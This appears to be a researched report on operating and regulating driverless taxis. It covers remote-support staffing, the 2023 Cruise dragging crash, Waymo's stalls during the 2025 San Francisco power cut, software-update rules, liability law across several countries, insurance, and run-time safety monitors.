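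In October 2026, four countries and a road-safety group proposed UN rule changes that fit these results. The system would give up control gradually as the person took over, and increase its control again if the vehicle started to respond unsafely. If the person was not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the vehicle would go to a minimal risk condition. This would prevent the worst handovers, but Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a system and its operator can itself introduce dangerous failures.

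Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, cite the Yerkes-Dodson law, a psychological rule that links performance to alertness and predicts that people perform poorly when they are under-stimulated or overloaded. A remote worker may experience both in one shift, for example when an hour of silence is followed by a dozen requests.

### How many remote workers a fleet needs

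Suppose each of 1,000 taxis sends a help request once every ten hours and each request takes three minutes to handle. The control room then gets 100 requests an hour, or 300 minutes of work, which keeps an average of five operators busy.

Five operators would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and the time lost in quiet spells never comes back. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates remote staffing with the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to calculate the chance that a caller has to wait. If requests arrive independently and their lengths vary in the way the formula assumes,

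average wait = chance of waiting × 3 minutes ÷ (operators − 5).

| Operators on duty | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 1 minute 46 seconds |
| 8 | 17% | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 4% | 1 second |

Eight operators therefore look sufficient for 1,000 taxis, but that number depends heavily on how often taxis need help. The lockdown paper assumes five minutes of help every 397 hours, based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. At that rate, 1,000 taxis would take up about a fifth of one operator's time. But cars may request advice much more often than they disengage in tests.

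The formula also assumes that taxis request help independently of one another. If a shared fault stops 200 taxis at once, they create 600 minutes of work for the operators. Eight operators would need 75 minutes to clear it if they did nothing else, and about three hours if the rest of the fleet kept asking for help at the usual rate. Clearing it in ten minutes would take 60 extra people. If the operators answer requests in order of arrival, a taxi that is blocking an ambulance may be helped last.

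Daw and colleagues modelled remote support with requests that arrive in batches, and found it far more efficient than a safety driver in every car. In their main example, however, a batch is many questions about one vehicle's possible futures, which the system sends to several people at once. Staffing is harder when many vehicles share a fault, and it is usually better to prevent the resulting requests or answer them all with one command.

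### The Cruise collision, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two reports commissioned by Cruise. After the light turned green, a woman walked onto the crossing at the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the taxi, which kept accelerating because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. Oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane.

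| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman cross, but its software does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid her |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour and its software registers a side impact |
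| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect while it is still moving |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month later, explains why the taxi moved again. The software's response depended on the type of collision, and in many cases it was to pull over out of traffic. It had wrongly registered a side impact, so the taxi pulled over. The taxi might have gone on for 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip, which triggered a stop.

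The remote staff connected quickly, but the taxi had not waited for them. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move after hitting what it judged might be a person. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to fierce criticism of robotaxis that had blocked traffic. This is conjecture, but the criticism did give designers a reason to get stopped cars out of the road.

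The people responsible for the vehicle also responded poorly. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander called them two minutes after the crash. Remote staff had seen and heard the impact, yet the company first classed it as a minor collision. Its crisis team had no clear account of the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. Cruise kept its fleet running, and its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event.

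Cruise later estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 3.5 million miles a week in early 2026. At the estimated rate, a fleet driving that far would have one such collision every 3 to 29 weeks.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software and said the corrected version would have kept the taxi still.

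Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company admitted in November 2024 to filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports that the agency closed its defect investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating. Investigators had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision.

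The technical timeline comes largely from material that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, the reports show that the taxi should have stayed where it was.

### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

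Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused trouble by waiting for permission. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. At about 5 pm, though, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars sat at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about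 5:55 pm.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion or other drivers caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, reports that city records contain 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

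The two accounts differ about when the trouble started and ended. Waymo reported no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo out of their way. Most of the reports to the city date from between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. Suspension stops new rides immediately, but the cars still have to get off the road through the same dark junctions. The cars also obstructed one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that staff may need to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

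Philip Koopman, who had analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A similar but smaller incident had occurred in the city six months earlier, during an emergency on 8 June, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without an effective response. The company dealt with the problem after the mayor sent a text message.

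Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dark traffic lights, and staff can mark a whole district as blacked out so that the cars need fewer confirmations. The second change is more valuable because it prevents a queue of requests from forming. But both changes are specific to traffic lights, and an earthquake could produce 200 simultaneous requests about something else.

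At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, at least 63 cars had needed manual retrieval. Waymo declined to disclose how long cars had blocked traffic, its ratio of remote workers to vehicles, or when it would add capacity. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate whether the next surge would overwhelm Waymo. In May, at state officials' request, Waymo also submitted its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

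San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the outage showed a need to regulate remote operations. The UN working group has a British suggestion, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, for rules on how a vehicle must perform when expected remote support does not arrive.

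### When firefighters need to move a car

San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a robotaxi with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release control to a firefighter, who drives it away. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency, and the second and third depend on someone at the company answering.

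The city also messages companies to keep their cars away from emergencies. On the night of the power cut, it sent the first such message about a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 pm. A Waymo fully blocked the street anyway, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold. City officials and Waymo have since agreed that the company relies too much on first responders to remove its cars.

Spayne and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the British defence ministry and industry, and heard of developers of autonomous ships and cars who had assumed that nobody would ever need manual control. Some had to add it later, and others abandoned their trials. The interviewees thought autonomy should be adjustable, like the volume on a radio. If a robotaxi has no steering wheel, firefighters and others on the scene need another way to move it, such as a plug-in controller limited to walking pace.

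### Software updates and recalls

UN Regulation No. 156 sets rules for updating vehicle software in countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. Before each update, it must identify the vehicles concerned, check that the new software is compatible with them, and assess whether the change affects any approved system or the vehicle's overall safety. If an approval is affected, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing the update. The vehicle must reject updates that are not authentic, and return to the old version or a safe state if an installation fails.

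These rules make it possible to know which software each taxi has and why the company changed it. They don't specify how much testing is enough to show that a new pedestrian detector is safer than the old one. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a similar management system for artificial intelligence, under which model updates would not need re-approval. That would let companies correct faults faster, but regulators would have to rely more on the companies' judgement.

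In the United States, a recall is a formal remedy for a safety defect, and the car doesn't have to go to a garage if software can fix it. A recall may even follow the repair. After one of its cars hit a bus, Cruise had new software on every affected vehicle by 25 March 2023, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on the same defect covers 300 vehicles and is dated 3 April. The recall made the defect public and recorded the remedy.

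After an update, engineers first need to replay the original failure. Cruise did this when it established that a car running its corrected software would have stayed still on 2 October. Engineers also need to look for new faults that the update introduced. A taxi that never moves after a collision cannot drag anyone, but it might remain on a railway crossing. They therefore need to simulate collisions after which the taxi should move, as well as ones after which it should stay still, and they should rerun the tests that the previous version passed.

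Releasing an update gradually can reveal common faults before they reach the whole fleet, but it will not reveal rare ones. If 50 taxis try the new version first and each drives 150 miles a day, they cover 7,500 miles a day in total. They would take more than three and a half years, on average, to encounter a fault that appears once in 10 million miles.

### When stopping is unsafe

Koopman calls the minimal risk condition "at best, a relative statement" about safety. A taxi that stops in a tunnel fire or in front of a fire station may face or cause more danger than one that keeps going. Stopping suddenly can also cause a crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on unexpected braking describes the risk of a closely following vehicle hitting the taxi from behind. A drone cannot stop in the air for long, so it needs somewhere to land, and a ship without power drifts.

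Whether a machine should wait or move depends partly on how soon an operator can answer. Suppose a taxi at a dark traffic signal has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring somebody if it proceeds without confirmation. Waiting adds a risk of one in 10 million per minute, because the taxi may block an ambulance. On these invented figures, waiting is safer for up to ten minutes. The taxi should therefore ask if there are eight operators and the average wait is ten seconds, but proceed if 200 taxis have just asked the same question and the wait may exceed an hour.

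If there is a one-in-ten chance after a collision that somebody is under the car, almost any wait on a city street is safer than moving, although a car on a railway crossing with a train approaching would be an exception. A single time limit therefore cannot cover both a collision and a dark junction. A taxi that has waited ten minutes at a dark junction without an answer could turn out of the traffic and park, but after an unexplained impact it should stay still until a person has looked underneath.

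## Liability: who answers for harm

Even a well-managed fleet will sometimes injure people, and someone must then pay for the harm and answer for what went wrong. Legislators and judges decide who is liable, but the system's design determines whether anyone can trace responsibility after a crash. If the taxi keeps no record of its software version or the remote worker's last instruction, an injured pedestrian may have a good claim but be unable to prove who is liable. Topcu and colleagues note that root causes are easier to trace in a system that always takes the same action in the same state.

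A company can test traceability with a drill. An assessor picks a taxi and a minute from last month, and the company has to produce the software version, the remote instructions, the maintenance record, the supplier contracts and the insurance policy for that moment.

### Forms of responsibility

| Form | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm | The fleet company ignored reports of missed pedestrians |
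| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | The detector misses people in dark coats |
| Strict liability | A particular activity or thing caused the harm, even if everyone was careful | The company put the taxi on the road |
| Criminal responsibility | A person or company committed an offence, beyond reasonable doubt | A manager hid failed tests from the regulator |

In Europe, product liability is a kind of strict liability, so a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defect however careful it was. In the United States, proving that a design is defective often requires proving that a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to proving negligence. Insurance determines who pays for the harm, but it does not protect anyone from imprisonment.

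### One collision and six possible defendants

Suppose a self-driving taxi passes an unloading lorry on an unlit street and hits a woman in a dark coat. Her losses come to £400,000, and a court would find her a quarter to blame for stepping out without looking. A leasing firm owns the taxi, a fleet company runs it, a carmaker built it and a supplier wrote its driving software. A remote worker had just approved the path round the lorry. Two weeks earlier, the supplier had released a safety-critical update that improves the detection of dark clothing, but the fleet company had not installed it. In a variant of the case, a safety driver is sitting behind the wheel.

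| Defendant | Britain | Germany | A typical American state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing firm | Normally pays nothing | Pays nothing if the fleet company is the legal keeper | Federal law protects it unless it was careless itself |
| Safety driver | Liable for negligence | Liable unless they prove that they took care | Liable for negligence |
| Remote worker | Liable for negligence, though the employer usually pays | Liable for negligence, though the keeper's insurance pays | Liable for negligence, though the employer usually pays |
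| Fleet company | Its insurer pays first | Liable without fault | Liable for negligence, such as the missed update |
| Carmaker | Product liability, usually to the insurer | Product liability | Product liability |
| Software supplier | Negligence, because it is unsettled whether software alone is a product | Product liability under the new EU rules | Negligence or product liability |

### Britain's insurer-first scheme

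Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The woman does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the taxi was defective. The insurer pays her £300,000, after a reduction for her share of the blame. It would owe the same if the lorry driver's illegal parking had contributed to the accident, because the Act also covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused.

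The missed update does not reduce her compensation. A policy may exclude harm to an insured person who neglected a safety-critical update, but the insurer must still pay an outsider and may reclaim the money from the fleet company as far as the policy allows. It can also claim against anyone else who would have been liable to her, such as the software supplier. She does not have to wait for the dispute over the cause to be settled before she is paid.

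The scheme does not cover the variant with a safety driver, because under the Act a vehicle is driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it. The woman would have to make an ordinary negligence claim. The scheme does not yet help anyone else in practice either. It has been in force since 2021, but Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* reports that the government had not published the list of vehicles it applies to. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the wider system, including authorisation, to be fully in place.

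Criminal responsibility will depend on who is in the vehicle. If a private car can drive itself for part of a journey, the person in a position to take over is its *user-in-charge*. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, that person commits no offence as a result of how the car drives itself. They lose this immunity if they don't take over within the time allowed after a request. If they take over just before a crash that the car has made likely, they are guilty only if their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Defendants must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, which would be difficult without the recorder's timestamps.

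A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge. Instead, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), an *authorised self-driving entity* is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator is responsible for matters such as maintenance and insurance. Both companies can face civil penalties. The Law Commissions found that existing offences, including corporate manslaughter and fraud, left gaps, so the Act also makes it a crime to misrepresent or withhold information that affects safety.

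### Germany's liable keeper

German road traffic law makes a vehicle's *keeper*, usually whoever runs it at their own expense, liable for injuries caused by its operation. The keeper can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a landslide. A software fault would not qualify. The injured woman can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, but her compensation is reduced by her share of the blame. Liability without fault is limited to €10 million per accident for automated driving, twice the usual limit for injuries, but the limit does not apply if she proves negligence.

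A German driverless vehicle also needs a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely approve manoeuvres or switch off the driving system. The keeper must insure the supervisor too, so that a victim can be paid even if the supervisor made the mistake and has no money.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The keeper's insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for such claims, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of them had published draft bills. Germany's government had adopted one in December 2025, according to the *PLD implementation tracker*. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, the directive covers products placed on the market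 after 8 December 2026. A fleet may therefore contain identical taxis under different rules for years.

According to Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI*, the main change is that liability without fault extends to software, whether sold separately or built into another product. The woman could therefore claim full compensation from either the carmaker or the software supplier. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its sale. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm.

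Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or the lack of one needed for safety, that was within the manufacturer's control. In the invented case, the supplier had released the update but the fleet company had failed to install it. Releasing the update protects the supplier from a claim that it was missing, but not from a claim that the taxi already failed to detect dark coats when it was sold.

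Claimants also get help with evidence. If the woman presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court must presume that the taxi was defective if the company does not comply, if the taxi breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Driving into somebody at noon on an empty road might count as an obvious malfunction, but failing to detect somebody in a dark coat in the rain probably would not. If technical complexity still makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, she needs to show only that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

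Some American courts apply a similar presumption. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

A second EU proposal, the European Commission's 2022 *AI Liability Directive*, would have helped claimants who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven breach of duty had caused the system's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it later that year. A negligence claim against a fleet company, which did not make the taxi, therefore still depends on national law.

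### American states and the division of fault

In the United States, a jury may have to divide the fault by percentage. Suppose the woman's losses are $400,000 and a jury in Florida assigns 25% of the fault to her, 45% to the software supplier and 30% to the fleet company. The supplier owes $180,000 and the fleet company $120,000. If the supplier is bankrupt and pays nothing, she gets only $120,000, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay just its own share. Some other states would let her collect the whole $300,000 from the fleet company.

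### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known American verdict on driving software, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise throughout. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He was also pressing the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, both of whom were standing beside the SUV.

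Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes two alleged design defects. The first is that drivers could switch on Autopilot anywhere, though Tesla's instructions restricted it to divided, limited-access highways. The second is that the car did too little to keep drivers attentive. It had locked the driver, McGee, out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for ignoring warnings, once on the same drive, but he could restore it each time by shifting into park and back into drive.

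In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the harm at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of that share was for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, so the jury could not order McGee to pay the other $86 million or so.

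Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

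*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla. The Chamber, a business federation, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the missing features the plaintiffs identified, such as camera-based driver monitoring, were not standard then. Florida law does require courts to judge a design by the knowledge of its time. But the Chamber's argument is weak against the complaint about lockouts, because Tesla could have imposed a longer lockout without new hardware. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought this would have prevented the crash.

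The 33% figure is a poor guide to cases involving driverless taxis because they have no driver to bear the other two-thirds of the blame. The handling of evidence is more relevant to those cases. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

### A duty of care for the computer driver

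Product liability is a slow and expensive way to deal with an ordinary driving mistake, because it can require examining the driving system's internals and proposing a better design. Neither is needed when a human driver runs a red light. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen and Philip Koopman propose that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. A computer cannot pay damages, so its manufacturer would pay for harm caused by driving that would be negligent for a person.

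Widen and Koopman's rule would fill a gap in some state laws. Florida, for example, treats an active automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, but the system has no money to pay damages. Under the rule, the woman in the dark coat would have to show that a careful driver would have slowed down beside the lorry, and she would not need an expert on neural networks to do so.

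A manufacturer would have to pay for a mistake even if its fleet had far fewer crashes than human drivers. It might object to this, but a safer fleet would also have fewer claims to pay. A more serious difficulty is that a taxi with laser sensors may be able to avoid crashes that no human could. A human standard would excuse the taxi if it failed to avoid them, so injured people would still need product liability alongside the new duty.

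Shared control needs a different liability rule. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), Widen and Koopman suggest that a person asked to take over should have at least ten seconds before any blame can pass to them. Experiments on handovers suggest that some drivers need longer.

### Operators who take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the risk that a human supervisor with little real control over a system will be blamed for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers. She called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and gave less attention to the design of the systems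 they were using.

After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's account fits this case only partly, because Vasquez could have watched the road instead of her phone, although attention predictably lapses when people supervise a machine that rarely requires intervention.

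A remote worker who approves a path from poor video after a few seconds' thought would be easier to blame unfairly. Before a company makes such workers responsible for a decision, it should be able to show from timed trials that they have enough time and information to refuse.

### Whether liability makes machines safer

The economic argument for liability is that a company which has to pay for injuries will spend money to prevent them. Suppose a software fix costs £3 million a year and prevents £4 million of harm. A company that pays for all the harm will make the fix. If it expects to pay for only half, the fix saves it £2 million and it has no financial reason to go ahead. Delay can have a similar effect. At a discount rate of 8%, a payment of £4 million seven years from now is worth

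£4 million ÷ 1.08⁷ ≈ £2.3 million

today, which is again less than the cost of the fix, unless the court adds interest.

Economists sometimes justify punitive damages as a correction for harm that companies don't pay for. On this theory, a company that pays in only one case out of *n* should pay *n* times the harm in that case. Tesla's total in *Benavides* is about 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be the right amount on this theory if companies paid in roughly one similar case in six, but nobody knows the real proportion. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that punitive damages are for wrongdoing, and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

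The Chamber warns that large awards will make manufacturers abandon new safety features. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested a broader form of this claim on American manufacturers in 1993. They found that higher liability costs were usually associated with more product research, and with less only where the costs were very high. An award of $200 million could be in that range for a small developer, but is much less likely to be for Tesla.

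Direct evidence that liability makes autonomous vehicles safer is lacking, and the evidence on human drivers is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that American no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for crashes, had raised traffic deaths by about 10%, but Paul Heaton and Eric Helland later found no such effect. In Tesla's case, regulation came first, with the company recalling about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, 20 months before the *Benavides* verdict.

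#### What an insurer can price

Insurance can provide an incentive earlier than a lawsuit, because a company pays its premium before any crash. But insurers have to work with limited data, and often use a formula of this kind:

premium = *Z* × the fleet's own expected claims + (1 − *Z*) × the average for similar fleets,

plus costs and profit. *Z* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount of data about the fleet. If a new fleet has half the average claims and *Z* is 0.2, its premium falls by only 10%. The company gets little reward for its better software until it has driven many more miles, and an update may make the insurer trust the old record less.

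Insurers have nonetheless begun to adjust their prices. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would roughly halve its rate per mile for Tesla owners while Full Self-Driving was on. That encourages owners to use the system, but it gives Tesla only an indirect reason to improve it. A robotaxi company that pays its own premiums or covers its own losses has a stronger incentive to improve its system.

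British insurers will also need vehicle data to settle claims. Browne Jacobson's *Autonomous vehicles framework* quotes the government's view that insurers will need timestamps showing whether the driving system was active, and adds that the government may require companies to share data. Keoghs' *Autonomous Vehicles Policy* notes that it is still unclear who bears the burden of proof if data are missing or withheld. Britain could follow the EU and presume a defect when a company fails to disclose its data. Otherwise, a company might pay less by keeping poor records.

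#### Claims that teach engineers little

More than six years passed between the crash in Key Largo and the verdict, and by then Tesla had replaced the 2019 software many times. Other cases never reach a verdict. In September 2026, Tesla settled a claim over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in 2023, killing the driver. The terms are confidential, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A settlement compensates the family sooner, but other manufacturers do not learn what a trial would have revealed about the design.

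Arbitration also keeps cases out of open court, because a private arbitrator decides the claim. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple's injury claim against Uber to arbitration because their daughter had accepted the company's terms while ordering food on her mother's phone. A robotaxi company could use similar terms for its passengers, but pedestrians would not have accepted them.

The cost of proving causation discourages small claims especially. Suppose a taxi brakes too hard and injures a passenger, who could claim £5,000 in damages. If an expert charges £50,000 to establish why it braked, it makes no sense for the passenger to sue, even if the same fault has hurt 50 people. Under Britain's insurer-first scheme, one insurer might pay all 50 claims, a total of £250,000. It would then have a reason to hire the expert and pursue the software supplier, if it could get the data.

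## Protection inside the machine or in external infrastructure

A taxi company that expects to pay for collisions can buy better sensors for its cars or help pay for sensors beside the road. Suppose a woman is about to step out from behind a parked van. With protection on board, the taxi passes the van at 15 miles an hour because its sensors cannot detect anyone behind it. With protection outside, a camera on a lamp-post detects her and a roadside computer sends the taxi a command to stop. In a shared design, the camera sends a warning and the taxi calculates how hard to brake.

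### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

A *run-time monitor* is a simpler component that checks a complex controller during operation and can override it. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an influential version, the *Simplex* pattern, in the 1990s. In the taxi it might work like this:

1. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, chooses a path and a speed.
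2. Ten times a second, a checker measures the taxi's speed and its distance from the nearest object in its path.
3. A switching rule compares that distance with the distance a simpler controller would need to stop.
4. If the gap is too short, the simpler controller takes over and brakes.

The rule could be to switch when

distance ≤ stopping distance + margin.

At 30 miles an hour on a wet road, a simple controller that reacts within 0.3 seconds needs about 22 metres to stop the taxi. With a margin of 2 metres, it takes over when an obstacle is 24 metres away. It does this even if the neural network was about to brake at 20 metres, because neither controller could stop in that distance. To prevent the two controllers from alternating several times a second, engineers can require a longer gap, say 35 metres, before returning control to the neural network.

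With this design, engineers only have to prove that the checker, the rule and the simple controller work, which is much easier than proving that the neural network always brakes in time. Sha's example from aviation was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the second controller can still fly it safely.

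The proof fails if the checker receives wrong information. If it uses the same pedestrian detector as the neural network, both may miss a woman in a dark coat. A checker with its own laser sensor is more independent, but it may brake for steam or a plastic bag. At ten checks a second, one false alarm per million checks makes a taxi brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 taxis, that would happen 36 times an hour, each time risking a rear-end collision.

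### Detecting a departure from certified conditions

Engineers can also monitor whether the conditions behind a machine's approval still hold. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), call this *self-certification*. The machine compares a "self model" of its components' current state with a "safety model" of the limits and assumptions from its certification. The name is a little misleading, because the machine does not approve itself. If it is about to leave its certified limits, it should act to stop the problem getting worse.

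Their worked example is a drone that must report its flight status to a ground station at least once a second. In its self model, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When diagnostics report a damaged antenna, a monitor infers that the drone cannot send and so will breach the reporting requirement. It alerts the decision software, which looks for another way to continue. If there is none, the drone may make an emergency landing.

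The monitor's conclusion is too strong, because a drone that cannot both transmit and receive may still be able to do one of them. Fisher and colleagues have the decision software check whether only reception has failed. If the monitor landed the drone without this check, it could end a flight that still met the requirement.

The same method would work for the taxi. A monitor can easily detect when a sensor delivers 10 readings a second instead of the expected 20, but wrong readings delivered at the right rate are harder to detect.

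Fisher and colleagues expected to write their first monitors by hand, because extracting the limits automatically from long safety documents would be extremely complex. A monitor also can't detect a breach of an assumption that nobody wrote down. If the taxi was approved on the assumption that it would operate in a city without trams, but nobody recorded this, it could drive into a town with trams without any monitor raising an alarm.

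### Fences and railway signals

Factories have long protected people from robots with equipment outside the robot. If somebody opens the gate in a robot's safety fence, a switch cuts power to the motors, regardless of the software's commands. Some factories use a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when somebody breaks one. Under ISO 13855, a machine-safety standard, engineers typically allow for a person approaching at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, the curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres away from it, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm.

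Lloyd's Register Foundation describes a similar arrangement in mines. An operator controls a vehicle while it scoops up material, and the vehicle then drives itself through passages closed to people. It can also drive faster because nobody is in the way. A mine owner can alter the passages and keep people out of them, but a taxi company has no such control over city streets.

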